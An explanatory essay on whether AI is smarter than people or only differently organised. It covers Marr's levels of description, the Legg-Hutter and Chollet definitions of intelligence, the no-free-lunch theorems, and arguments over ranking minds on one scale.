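# Is AI Smarter Than People, or Only Differently Organised?

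## What is claimed when AI is called smarter

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for work people normally do by thinking, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or choosing a chess move. Researchers, philosophers and journalists disagree about whether these systems are becoming smarter than people or only work differently. Whittle and Salvado (2023) report that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research that today's systems build on, thinks AI can become smarter than people and is also a different form of intelligence from ours. Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology on his website The Technium, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless idea.

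In May 2026 Hinton told an audience in New York that AI would get "much more intelligent than us". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, he pointed to chess, Go, and a proof that an AI had found that morning for a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply. Some academics think AI has already reached human-level intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its conclusion that artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". By contrast, the AI researcher Julian Togelius argues in *Complementary Intelligence* (2026) that asking whether humans or machines are "more intelligent" actively harms our understanding of both.

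People on every side of this tend to run three claims together:

1. The performance claim: AI outperforms people. On a stated set of tasks, under stated conditions, the system gets more done or gets it right more often. What a system can get done in this sense is its capability.
2. The organisation claim: AI has a different organisation. It encodes information in other forms than people do and runs other procedures on it, whatever the results.
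3. The beyond-us claim: people cannot follow AI because it is beyond them. When someone fails to see why a system gave its answer, the reason is that the system's thinking exceeds human intelligence.

### How the systems come about

Most of the systems in the dispute are neural networks. A neural network is a program that simulates idealised neurons in layers, which The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* compares to the floors of a tall building. The pixels of a photograph go in at the bottom, each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them up, and the top layer gives the answer, say the breed of a dog. Every connection between two neurons has a strength, a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number *x* by the weight *w* of its connection, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

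output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Each of these steps can be understood. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and GPT-3, a model from OpenAI, has about 175 billion of them.

Nobody sets those numbers by hand. Training starts from arbitrary weights, feeds in an example and measures how far the output falls from the right answer. This measure is the loss, *L*. An algorithm called back-propagation works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers it:

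new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Repeating the step over vast numbers of examples is gradient descent, the usual form of what engineers call optimisation. Engineers choose the network's layout, the data and the loss, but the process produces the weights and whatever method the network ends up using. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, and gives this as the reason researchers typically do not know how their models perform a given task.

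A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In an example from The Yale Review, a model given "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" should assign a high probability to "deserved" or "expected" and almost none to "grapes". The model's error, called the loss, is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Further training on conversations and on human workers' choices between rival answers turns the model into a chatbot. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers, often by rewarding correct answers.

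When a company or newspaper announces that AI has overtaken people, the evidence is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K consists of over eight thousand school word problems, and FrontierMath of several hundred problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. A benchmark score normally records the share of right answers, not how the system reached them. The Yale Review describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because the photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. Some test questions also appear in the training data, so a high score may reflect memory.

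### Three levels of description

The computational neuroscientist David Marr (1982) held that to fully understand a machine that processes information, one must be able to describe it at three levels.

The top level is the task, meaning what the machine computes and why. A chess program receives a position and has to return a move that improves its chances of winning. The middle level is the representation and the procedure, meaning how the program encodes the board and which steps lead from that encoding to a move. Programs can differ widely at this level. One might look up positions in a stored list, another might try out moves and replies several turns deep and score the resulting positions, and another might use a neural network trained to rate a position without looking ahead. Strong programs combine these methods. The bottom level is the physical machinery, normally a processor and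 its memory, though a person with pencil and paper could carry out the same steps.

Marr stressed that the levels constrain each other only loosely. A child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying where necessary, may be using the same procedure as a cash register, in entirely different machinery. The choice of representation also has a large effect on which tasks are easy. The decimal form 37 makes it easy to see whether the number is a power of ten, while the binary form 100101 makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two. Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. A system that encodes information in an unfamiliar way should therefore do some things easily that people find hard, and have difficulty with some things that people find easy.

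"Differently organised" describes the middle level, that of procedures and representations, which is the least understood level of a neural network. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that people write the training objective and so understand it well, whereas the network learns its procedures and representations, which are often opaque.

Keeping the levels apart also clears up an apparent contradiction in Hinton's position. In a 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he called AI "a completely different form of intelligence". Yet Hinton (2025), in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, writes that computers now understand language "in much the same way as people", by turning words into sets of features and adjusting the features until the meanings fit together. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton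 (2023) mostly contrasts hardware. Exactly the same digital model can run on many physically different machines, while biological computation depends on the quirks of one piece of tissue. So on Hinton's account, AI and people differ a great deal at the bottom level but rather little at the middle level, at least for language. Kelly locates the difference in the thinking itself. The two men therefore mean different things by "different", and evidence for one kind of difference need not be evidence for the other.

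Errors can provide evidence about the middle level because, as Marr observed, different procedures tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which researchers asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It succeeded 97% of the time when the right answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in written text. A person who counts item by item has no reason to show that pattern. Newer models may well count better, but the result is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply counting.

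Other findings in the same paper point towards similarity between models and people. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one, but GPT-4's estimates systematically broke this and related rules, in a pattern resembling the one psychologists had found in people. Like people, language models are also more inclined to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable. These shared errors do not prove that models and people use the same procedure, and models could pick up human biases from the writing they learn from. Still, the difference between them seems to be a matter of degree that varies from task to task.

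The scheme needs some care with language models. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls it a "leaky abstraction" because whoever uses it has to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and argue for that choice. For example, a chatbot that repeats a popular falsehood has done well if its task is to predict likely text, but has failed if its task is to answer the question.

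### How the claims bear on one another

Performance is how well a system does a task, and organisation is how it does the task, so either claim can be true without the other. The cash register adds by the same method as the child, but faster. GPT-4 counts to 29 by a different procedure from ours and does worse. A chess program that examines millions of positions before each move works differently from a human player and also wins.

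Intelligences that work differently can still be compared on a specific task, though some writers treat difference as if it ruled out comparison. Whittle and Salvado note that aeroplanes get their lift on a different principle from the flapping wings that early inventors copied, and say that planes are "no better or worse than birds". They infer that if AI is a fundamentally different intelligence, we cannot, or should not, compare it with ourselves. But an airliner is much better than a goose at carrying two hundred people across an ocean, and much worse at landing on a pond. Difference does cast doubt on an overall verdict, and Kelly's objection has force there. In The Technium, he grants that artificial minds already exceed ours in certain dimensions, but denies that these add up to a single quantity of which the machine has more.

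Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept the organisation claim and, for some domains, the performance claim. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and sometimes to produce, within one area, both a superhuman insight and a mistake that few people would make. On this view, Hinton's two statements about AI are compatible, provided that "smarter" means smarter at something in particular. The real disagreement with Kelly is over whether it can mean more than that.

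The beyond-us claim has a different standing because it infers a cause for an undisputed fact, that people often cannot tell how a system reached its output. Yampolskiy (2019) states that cause outright in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*: "We are simply not smart enough to understand certain concepts." He compares adults facing a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and has to make do with a story about a seed and an egg. He argues that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be out of reach for everyone, since no person has ever tested so high.

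This possibility is hard to rule out, and the analogy with children is somewhat persuasive. But an example in the same paper gives a reason not to infer it from present systems. Yampolskiy imagines a network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. A full account of a decision would list all the facts and their weights, which would be exact but useless. Naming only the one or two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the others also contributed. People cannot follow this network either, but that is because so many small influences go into its answer, and nothing in the example makes it smarter than a loan officer. Yampolskiy says that another AI would have the same trouble with the explanation.

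An AI model could baffle people just because it is large, because it encodes information in an unfamiliar way, because its training leaves no record of reasons, or because the company keeps its weights private. To support the claim that its reasoning is beyond human understanding, someone would have to show that people still fail to understand it after getting access, time and an explanation in terms suited to them, and that they fail because the reasoning is too difficult. Good test scores and strange internal workings do not establish this.

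### What has to be settled

Part of the trouble is the word "intelligence". In one common working sense, it means the capacity to use information to reach goals across many tasks and settings. Knowledge is the information itself. Hinton says that large AI systems know thousands of times as much as any one person but are not nearly as creative as Newton. A skill is proficiency at one kind of task, like a calculator's at arithmetic. Consciousness is having experiences, and a system might solve problems of every kind without it. Kelly's list of conceivable minds in The Technium includes a general problem-solver with no self-awareness.

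The last of these distinctions already matters in the public debate. Hinton calls AI systems "beings", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that they are "interactive fiction". As Lichtenberg summarises the argument, saying what a human would say does not show that a model experiences anything. Marcus could be right about this even if the same model outperformed every mathematician alive.

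The performance claim leaves open what "smarter" measures. Testing it requires a definition precise enough that the results could support or contradict the claim, and a decision about whether wins on some tasks and losses on others can be combined into one ranking. When a machine wins because it is faster, remembers more or runs as thousands of copies, people may also reasonably disagree about whether it won by intelligence.

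The organisation claim raises the question of whether an AI's method should matter when its answers are good and, if it should, what separates sound reasoning from a lucky or borrowed result. The beyond-us claim depends on what causes the opacity and whether any remains once researchers have dealt with the ordinary causes.

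## Definitions that make intelligence measurable

Researchers have proposed several definitions of intelligence that produce a score. Two of the most precise can rank the same two systems differently. One measures how well a system reaches its goals across many environments, and the other measures how efficiently it gains new skills.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compare definitions that psychologists had proposed and look for what they share. They conclude that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn this into a formula:

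Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, and the other symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives information and chooses actions. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A program can be an agent, and so can a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It is a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next and what reward it gets. The sum Σ runs over all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
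- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the reference machine.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps track of the results will change its guess and earn more.

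The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. Some such weighting is necessary because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four terms and gives 58 for the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

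A sensible choice can still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will say yes without hesitation, but this time the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player who hasn't seen the pattern might survive. Since the score averages over a huge number of environments, this kind of luck affects it very little.

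The measure ranks simple cases much as one would expect. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does extremely well in one rather complex environment and poorly everywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not know where a person would rank, but they suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

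Nobody can compute the score, Υ, exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. Legg and Hutter therefore call Υ a definition, not a test. They propose to estimate it by generating random programs, using each as an environment, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) pursue this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

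### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game with a complexity of 1 bit and a maze with a complexity of 2 bits. The guessing game has the shorter description, so it gets a weight of 1/2, while the maze gets 1/4.

| | Reward in the game | Reward in the maze | Score if the game is simpler | Score if the maze is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
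| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.525 |

When the game is simpler, A scores ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.2 = 0.50, and B scores ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.8 = 0.45. If the maze is simpler instead, B leads by 0.525 to 0.325, although neither agent behaves differently. A is better by 0.4 in the game and B is better by 0.6 in the maze, so A scores higher overall only if the game has more than one and a half times the maze's weight.

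The order of the complexities can change because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A computer with a built-in command for drawing mazes needs only a short program to describe a maze. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing the reference machine changes each complexity by at most the length of a translator. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the example above, a difference of one bit reversed the ranking.

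Legg and Hutter saw this problem in 2007, but they expected the choice between simple reference machines to have only a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that if the choice is unrestricted, some reference machine puts AIXI close to the bottom of the scale. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts it close to the top.

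The construction for AIXI uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward. It then uses a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and all the others a combined weight of 0.001. Every environment still has some weight, so the measure is formally legitimate, but AIXI scores at most 0.001. An agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

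Leike and Hutter agree that reference machines like this are unnatural, but nobody had found a principled way to pick out the natural ones. They describe an earlier attempt to identify a preferred machine by how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the mathematical solution it needed does not exist. One could require the reference machine to have a short translator to some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

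There is also a proof that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, where dominating means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. So for any two agents whose results differ, some weighting of the environments ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher. I think this is a serious objection to a single absolute scale. It is a much weaker objection to a score reported with its reference machine, particularly if the ranking stays the same on several ordinary machines.

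### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

Some critics have argued that the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. According to these theorems, any two methods of learning or searching do equally well on average over every possible problem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves a version for sorting things into classes. With *n* classes, every method gets (*n* − 1)/*n* of the unseen cases wrong on average, the same as blind guessing.

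Suppose, for example, that the sky on each of three days is either blue or green, and that it was blue on the first two. Of the eight possible sequences, two begin with two blue days, and one of these ends in blue and the other in green. If all sequences are equally likely, the first two days give no information about the third, and the same would hold after a thousand years of blue skies. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems exclude cases a method has already seen so that it gets no credit for repeating its training examples.

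If every possible problem counts equally, nothing is smarter than anything else, and a person does no better than random guessing. Any useful measure of intelligence therefore has to favour some problems over others. Legg and Hutter point out that the no-free-lunch theorems do not rule out universal intelligence, because their own measure does not weight all environments equally. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some search methods outperform others when simple problems count for more and the search space is large enough, though the advantage may be small.

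The assumption of equal weights also fits the real world poorly. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the proofs need very strong assumptions about the absence of structure, and that a preference for simple patterns is enough to learn from data that contains them. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that intelligence is suited to worlds with regularities, not to all conceivable problems.

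However, none of this determines how much more a simple problem should count. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's effort to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematics. The regularity of our world gives some reason to favour orderly environments, but much less reason to halve an environment's weight with each extra bit needed to describe it, and it does not determine which reference machine to use.

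### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues against measuring intelligence by performance, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in the solution or adding training data. His examples include OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years' worth of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. After OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

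He separates the process that produces a skill from the skill itself. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the solution down as a program, the program can now solve the puzzle, but the intelligence was the engineer's. In the same way, Chollet attributes skill to a trained game-playing network and intelligence to the system that generated and trained it. The intelligence of a system is then the efficiency with which it turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks. Slightly simplified, his formula is:

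I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × G / (P + E)]

- ω is the value we place on learning the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as having learned it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning a sequence of training situations with feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to θ.
- P is prior knowledge: the share of the shortest solution to the task that the system already contains at the start, from 0 to 1.
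- E is experience: the relevant new information that the training offers the system, as a multiple of the length of that solution.
- G is generalisation difficulty: the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. It also runs from 0 to 1.

G is the least familiar of these. Suppose a system has to label points on a line, and its training examples are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if greater than zero". The next point is −0.1, and its correct label is true, so the short rule fails. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. A task has a high G when the simplest solution to the training examples works poorly on later ones. If the starting system already contains the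 solution, G is close to zero and the system gets almost no credit for succeeding.

### Ten examples or ten thousand

Two hypothetical systems reach a skill of 0.9 on the same task, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000. The task has a value of 1, both systems have P = 0.2 and G = 0.5, and each example provides 0.08 of the solution.

The quick learner absorbs everything it gets, so its experience is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 and its score is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.45. The slow learner takes in so little each time that the next example offers it nearly the same information again. If all 10,000 examples count in full, its experience is 800 and its score is about 0.0006. Chollet counts information rather than examples, so once a learner has absorbed what a set of examples can teach it, further repetitions add nothing to its experience.

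The two systems may get the same universal intelligence score. If both have finished learning before the test begins and now act alike, they collect the same rewards. If they learn during the test, the faster learner usually collects more, and Legg and Hutter point out that their measure does reward fast learning. The measure does not account for how a system became good before the test.

To apply Chollet's formula to a language model, one has to decide what counts as the system. If it is the training process, the text used in training counts as experience. If it is the finished model, the knowledge gained from that text counts as prior knowledge. The formula has both in the denominator, so the text lowers the score either way. A finished model could still score well by learning an unfamiliar game from a few examples, provided its training had not prepared it for that game.

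### Objections to the efficiency definition

An obvious objection is that intelligence involves more than learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though it accepts that such efficiency is one form intelligence takes. An engineer who has spent thirty years on bridges may have little left to learn about them, yet it would be odd to call her unintelligent when she designs one. Chollet could reply that designing the bridge shows her skill, while her intelligence shows in how she acquired it. He wants a definition that steers research towards flexible systems, and does not claim that his is the only true one.

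P, E and G are also hard to measure because they depend on the lengths of shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general and which again depend on the choice of machine. Chollet suggests a more practical comparison, which is to choose tasks that both systems can learn, give both similar starting knowledge, and see which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with small coloured grids, along these lines. Similar starting knowledge is hard to ensure because people have innate assumptions about objects and numbers, while models have whatever they retained from training.

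The values ω also depend on human judgement. Chollet disagrees on this point with Legg and Hutter, who wanted a measure free of any bias towards our species. He thinks a human frame of reference is necessary because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. In his view, we can only measure intelligence over a stated range of tasks, and the range we care about is our own. He accepts that a machine could be more efficient than people within that range, or could cover a wider one, and says such a machine would be more intelligent than us.

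I think he is right that someone has to choose the tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on such a choice, though less visibly, because the choice of reference machine determines how much each task counts.

### A proposal based on prediction

Newer definitions are meant to suit people and machines equally well. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges six existing definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: resemblance to the ordinary concept, exactness, usefulness to science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would have nothing to do with what we mean by the word.

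Chen thinks Legg and Hutter's approach, which he treats as a form of adaptation to the environment, covers too much. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and some viruses infect several species, yet few people would call either intelligent. He also thinks the approach underrates planning, but this criticism seems weak against the formula itself. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward at once, while climbing brings nothing now and a larger reward on the next step. An agent that looks two steps ahead scores higher.

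His objection to reward-based definitions in general is stronger. In a puzzle game, an AI system may pursue only points, while a person may give up some points to have more fun, so the person's score understates what they could do. Testers can ask people to aim for the highest score, but they cannot easily check how much each person cares about it.

Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions. This has some appeal, since a weather model that predicts storms but does nothing about them would meet only half of the definition, as would a gambler who wins without foreseeing anything. But turning the definition into a single score requires deciding which predictions matter, what counts as a benefit, and how to weigh accuracy against benefit. In the older formulas, the weights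 given to μ and the values ω express much the same choices.

### The question each definition answers

Carnap's work on probability suggests a way to understand the disagreement. As Chen recounts, Carnap found that scholars who argued about the correct definition of probability were often talking about different things. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and others meant how often something happens in the long run.

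Legg and Hutter's definition measures how much a system, as it is now, would achieve in environments it does not know in advance. Chollet's measures how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and practice, and Chen's measures how well it predicts what will happen and benefits from doing so. Legg and Hutter raise the case of a young child, who learns and adapts quickly but makes mistakes that any adult would avoid. Whether the child is as intelligent as the adult depends largely on which definition one uses.

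An AI model trained on an enormous amount of text might achieve more than most people across a wide range of environments and still be a much less efficient learner. It would then be smarter than people if intelligence means achievement across environments, but not if it means learning efficiency.

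## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's both give each mind a single number, but only after someone has chosen the tasks and how much each one counts. Critics of the single scale go further. They think there is no quantity of intelligence for such a number to measure, so calling a machine "smarter than people" is either meaningless or arbitrary. Others reply that one mind can be smarter than another even if no such scale exists. The dispute is partly philosophical and partly about how test scores behave, and there are now statistics on test scores for language models as well as for people.

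### The argument against a ladder

Kelly wrote his 2017 essay against a picture he finds in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It is a graph of intelligence with a single axis, on which a small animal sits near the bottom, a genius sits far above it, and machines can keep climbing past both. His argument in The Technium goes roughly like this:

1. There are many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and each comes in degrees.
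2. Different minds combine them in different proportions, and no known measure puts the combinations in order.
3. Every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything.
4. A machine that solves problems we cannot solve is therefore different from us, and calling it "smarter" is misleading.

Kelly supports the claim that there is no order by asking the reader to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. Nobody has scientific evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is dim in other ways. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old idea of an evolutionary ladder. Bacteria, cockroaches and people all descend from three billion years of unbroken successful reproduction, so in his view none of them is more evolved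 than the others.

Kelly's comparison with evolution doesn't help his argument much, since tortoises and cheetahs have equally long ancestries and cheetahs are still faster. His animal example is better, but it supports less than he wants. He allows that the eight animals might all have the same general intelligence, and objects only that nobody can measure it. Besides, even if nobody could rank parrots against octopuses, people could still rank gorillas above clams, and many other pairs as well.

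The claim about trade-offs is even weaker. Kelly points out that machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of minds, because a "do everything" mind will lose to specialised ones. But this compares general machines with specialised machines, not with people. A general program could play chess worse than the best chess engine and still beat every person alive. Trade-offs also apply when time, energy and material are fixed, and a system with much more of these than we have might outperform us in every respect.

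### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful version of the argument. They take intelligence in roughly the working sense, as the use of information to reach goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. To turn this into one number, someone has to divide thinking into types of task, weight each type, measure the system on all of them, and choose a rule for combining the results, perhaps one that penalises gross incompetence at anything important. They object that every step involves a choice that could reasonably have been made differently. If Model X puts a system's intelligence at 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different figure.

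Vision shows how much a ranking of minds depends on which abilities are counted and how they are weighted. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing. A measure of general intelligence that leaves vision out ignores a large part of what human minds do and of what AI researchers have worked on. If the measure includes vision, someone has to decide how much of it is worth a given amount of skill at verbal puzzles.

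Many definitions of artificial general intelligence treat the human level as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this standard keeps moving, since people stopped treating chess as a pinnacle of intellect once machines had mastered it. They also think it favours our species without good reason. Humans would fail a test of general ability designed around what dolphins can do. People cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

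Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish familiar from strange intelligence. An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it thinks like us. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do on tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms, so a chatbot could pass for a person in conversation and still be inwardly strange. On this account, a dog is more familiar than an octopus, and AI is stranger than either. These terms don't rank minds, because a strange system might be better or worse than a person at any given task. For the same reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against judging a system's overall ability from one ridiculous mistake or one excellent test result.

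The argument about Model X and Model Y is persuasive if reasonable weightings put the same two systems in different orders. But two models can give very different figures and still rank the systems in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", and researchers can measure how weak those correlations are.

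### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) trace much of the disagreement to two assumptions that researchers rarely state. Intelligence realists believe that intelligence is a single universal process of computation, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists believe that there are many such processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in its own surroundings, and that comparing the intelligence of different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

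Pluralists cite the desert ant, which lives on ground without landmarks and finds its way back by tracking how far and in which directions it has gone. In a forest full of obstacles, this method would fail badly and steering by landmarks would work much better. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere. Realists reply that ants and people are solving the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, with different approximate solutions. Pluralists answer that human observers impose the description "route planning" on the ant. In their view, the ant follows whatever cues happened to help its ancestors survive, and its problem is different from ours.

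The pluralist seems to go too far in denying that differently organised systems can be compared. A researcher can release an ant and a small robot on the same patch of sand and measure how far from the nest each ends up. The two distances are comparable whatever problem the ant is solving. The pluralist has a much better case against treating the shorter distance as a sign of greater general intelligence.

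Oldenburg and colleagues also admit that strict pluralism can make the word "intelligence" meaningless. If intelligence means having a way of thinking that works in one's own environment, then almost every species that has survived is intelligent. "A concept that applies to everything explains nothing", they write. They suggest that pluralists might do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is, or how innovative it is compared with them. But these questions still compare systems, and someone who says that a machine is more dangerous to us than a wolf has ranked the two even without mentioning intelligence.

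Strict pluralism is also incompatible with much of what critics of a single scale say. Kelly calls the calculator a genius at mathematics, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe AI as superhuman in some domains. Both statements compare machines with people on a common measure. They fit a moderate view, in which particular capacities can be compared and only the overall total is in doubt. Realists can be moderate too. Oldenburg and colleagues note that a researcher can believe in one underlying process and still test each domain separately, because no universal measure is available yet. Even belief in an optimal process does not require ranking all minds on one scale, since different systems could be optimal under different limits of time or memory.

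### Being smarter without a scale

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, grants all five of his theses for the sake of argument but concludes that superintelligence could still exist. A machine could outperform us without being like us or having unlimited abilities. The post then addresses the claim that intelligence has many dimensions by comparing it to playing centre field in baseball, which also takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the position than the post's author, because each is better at every one of those skills.

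One agent dominates another over a short list of tasks if it does no worse on any of them and better on at least one. In the guessing game and the maze, neither agent A nor agent B dominated the other, so their order depended on the weights given to the two tasks. A third agent, C, can now be added to the comparison.

| | Guessing game | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
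| Agent C | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Let the game have weight w₁ and the maze weight w₂, both greater than zero. C's lead over each rival is then:

C − A = 0.05w₁ + 0.65w₂

C − B = 0.45w₁ + 0.05w₂

Both leads are positive whatever the weights are. C also comes first if we judge each agent by its worst score instead of its average, with 0.85 to B's 0.5 and A's 0.2. Any rule that gives a higher score for better results on each task will put C first. Dominance does not require a common unit, because it compares the agents on each task separately and never adds game points to maze points. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model Y may give C a very different score, but not a lower rank.

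The verdict holds only for the tasks on the list. If someone adds a drawing task on which C scores 0.1 and A scores 0.3, C no longer dominates A. If the game and the maze have equal weight, A ranks above C once drawing has more than three and a half times the weight of either. Dividing the tasks more finely can also remove dominance. C is better at mazes on average but might lose to B on very small ones, in which case it would not dominate B on a list that separates small mazes from large ones. A commenter on the Princeton post raised a related doubt, saying that we know fairly well which skills make up centre fielding but questioning whether we understand intelligence equally well.

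Even when each mind is better than the other at some task, a ranking can still be firm if all reasonable weightings of the tasks give the same order. If everyone involved thinks the game matters at least twice as much as the maze, then A is ahead of B for their purposes, even though a different weighting could reverse the order.

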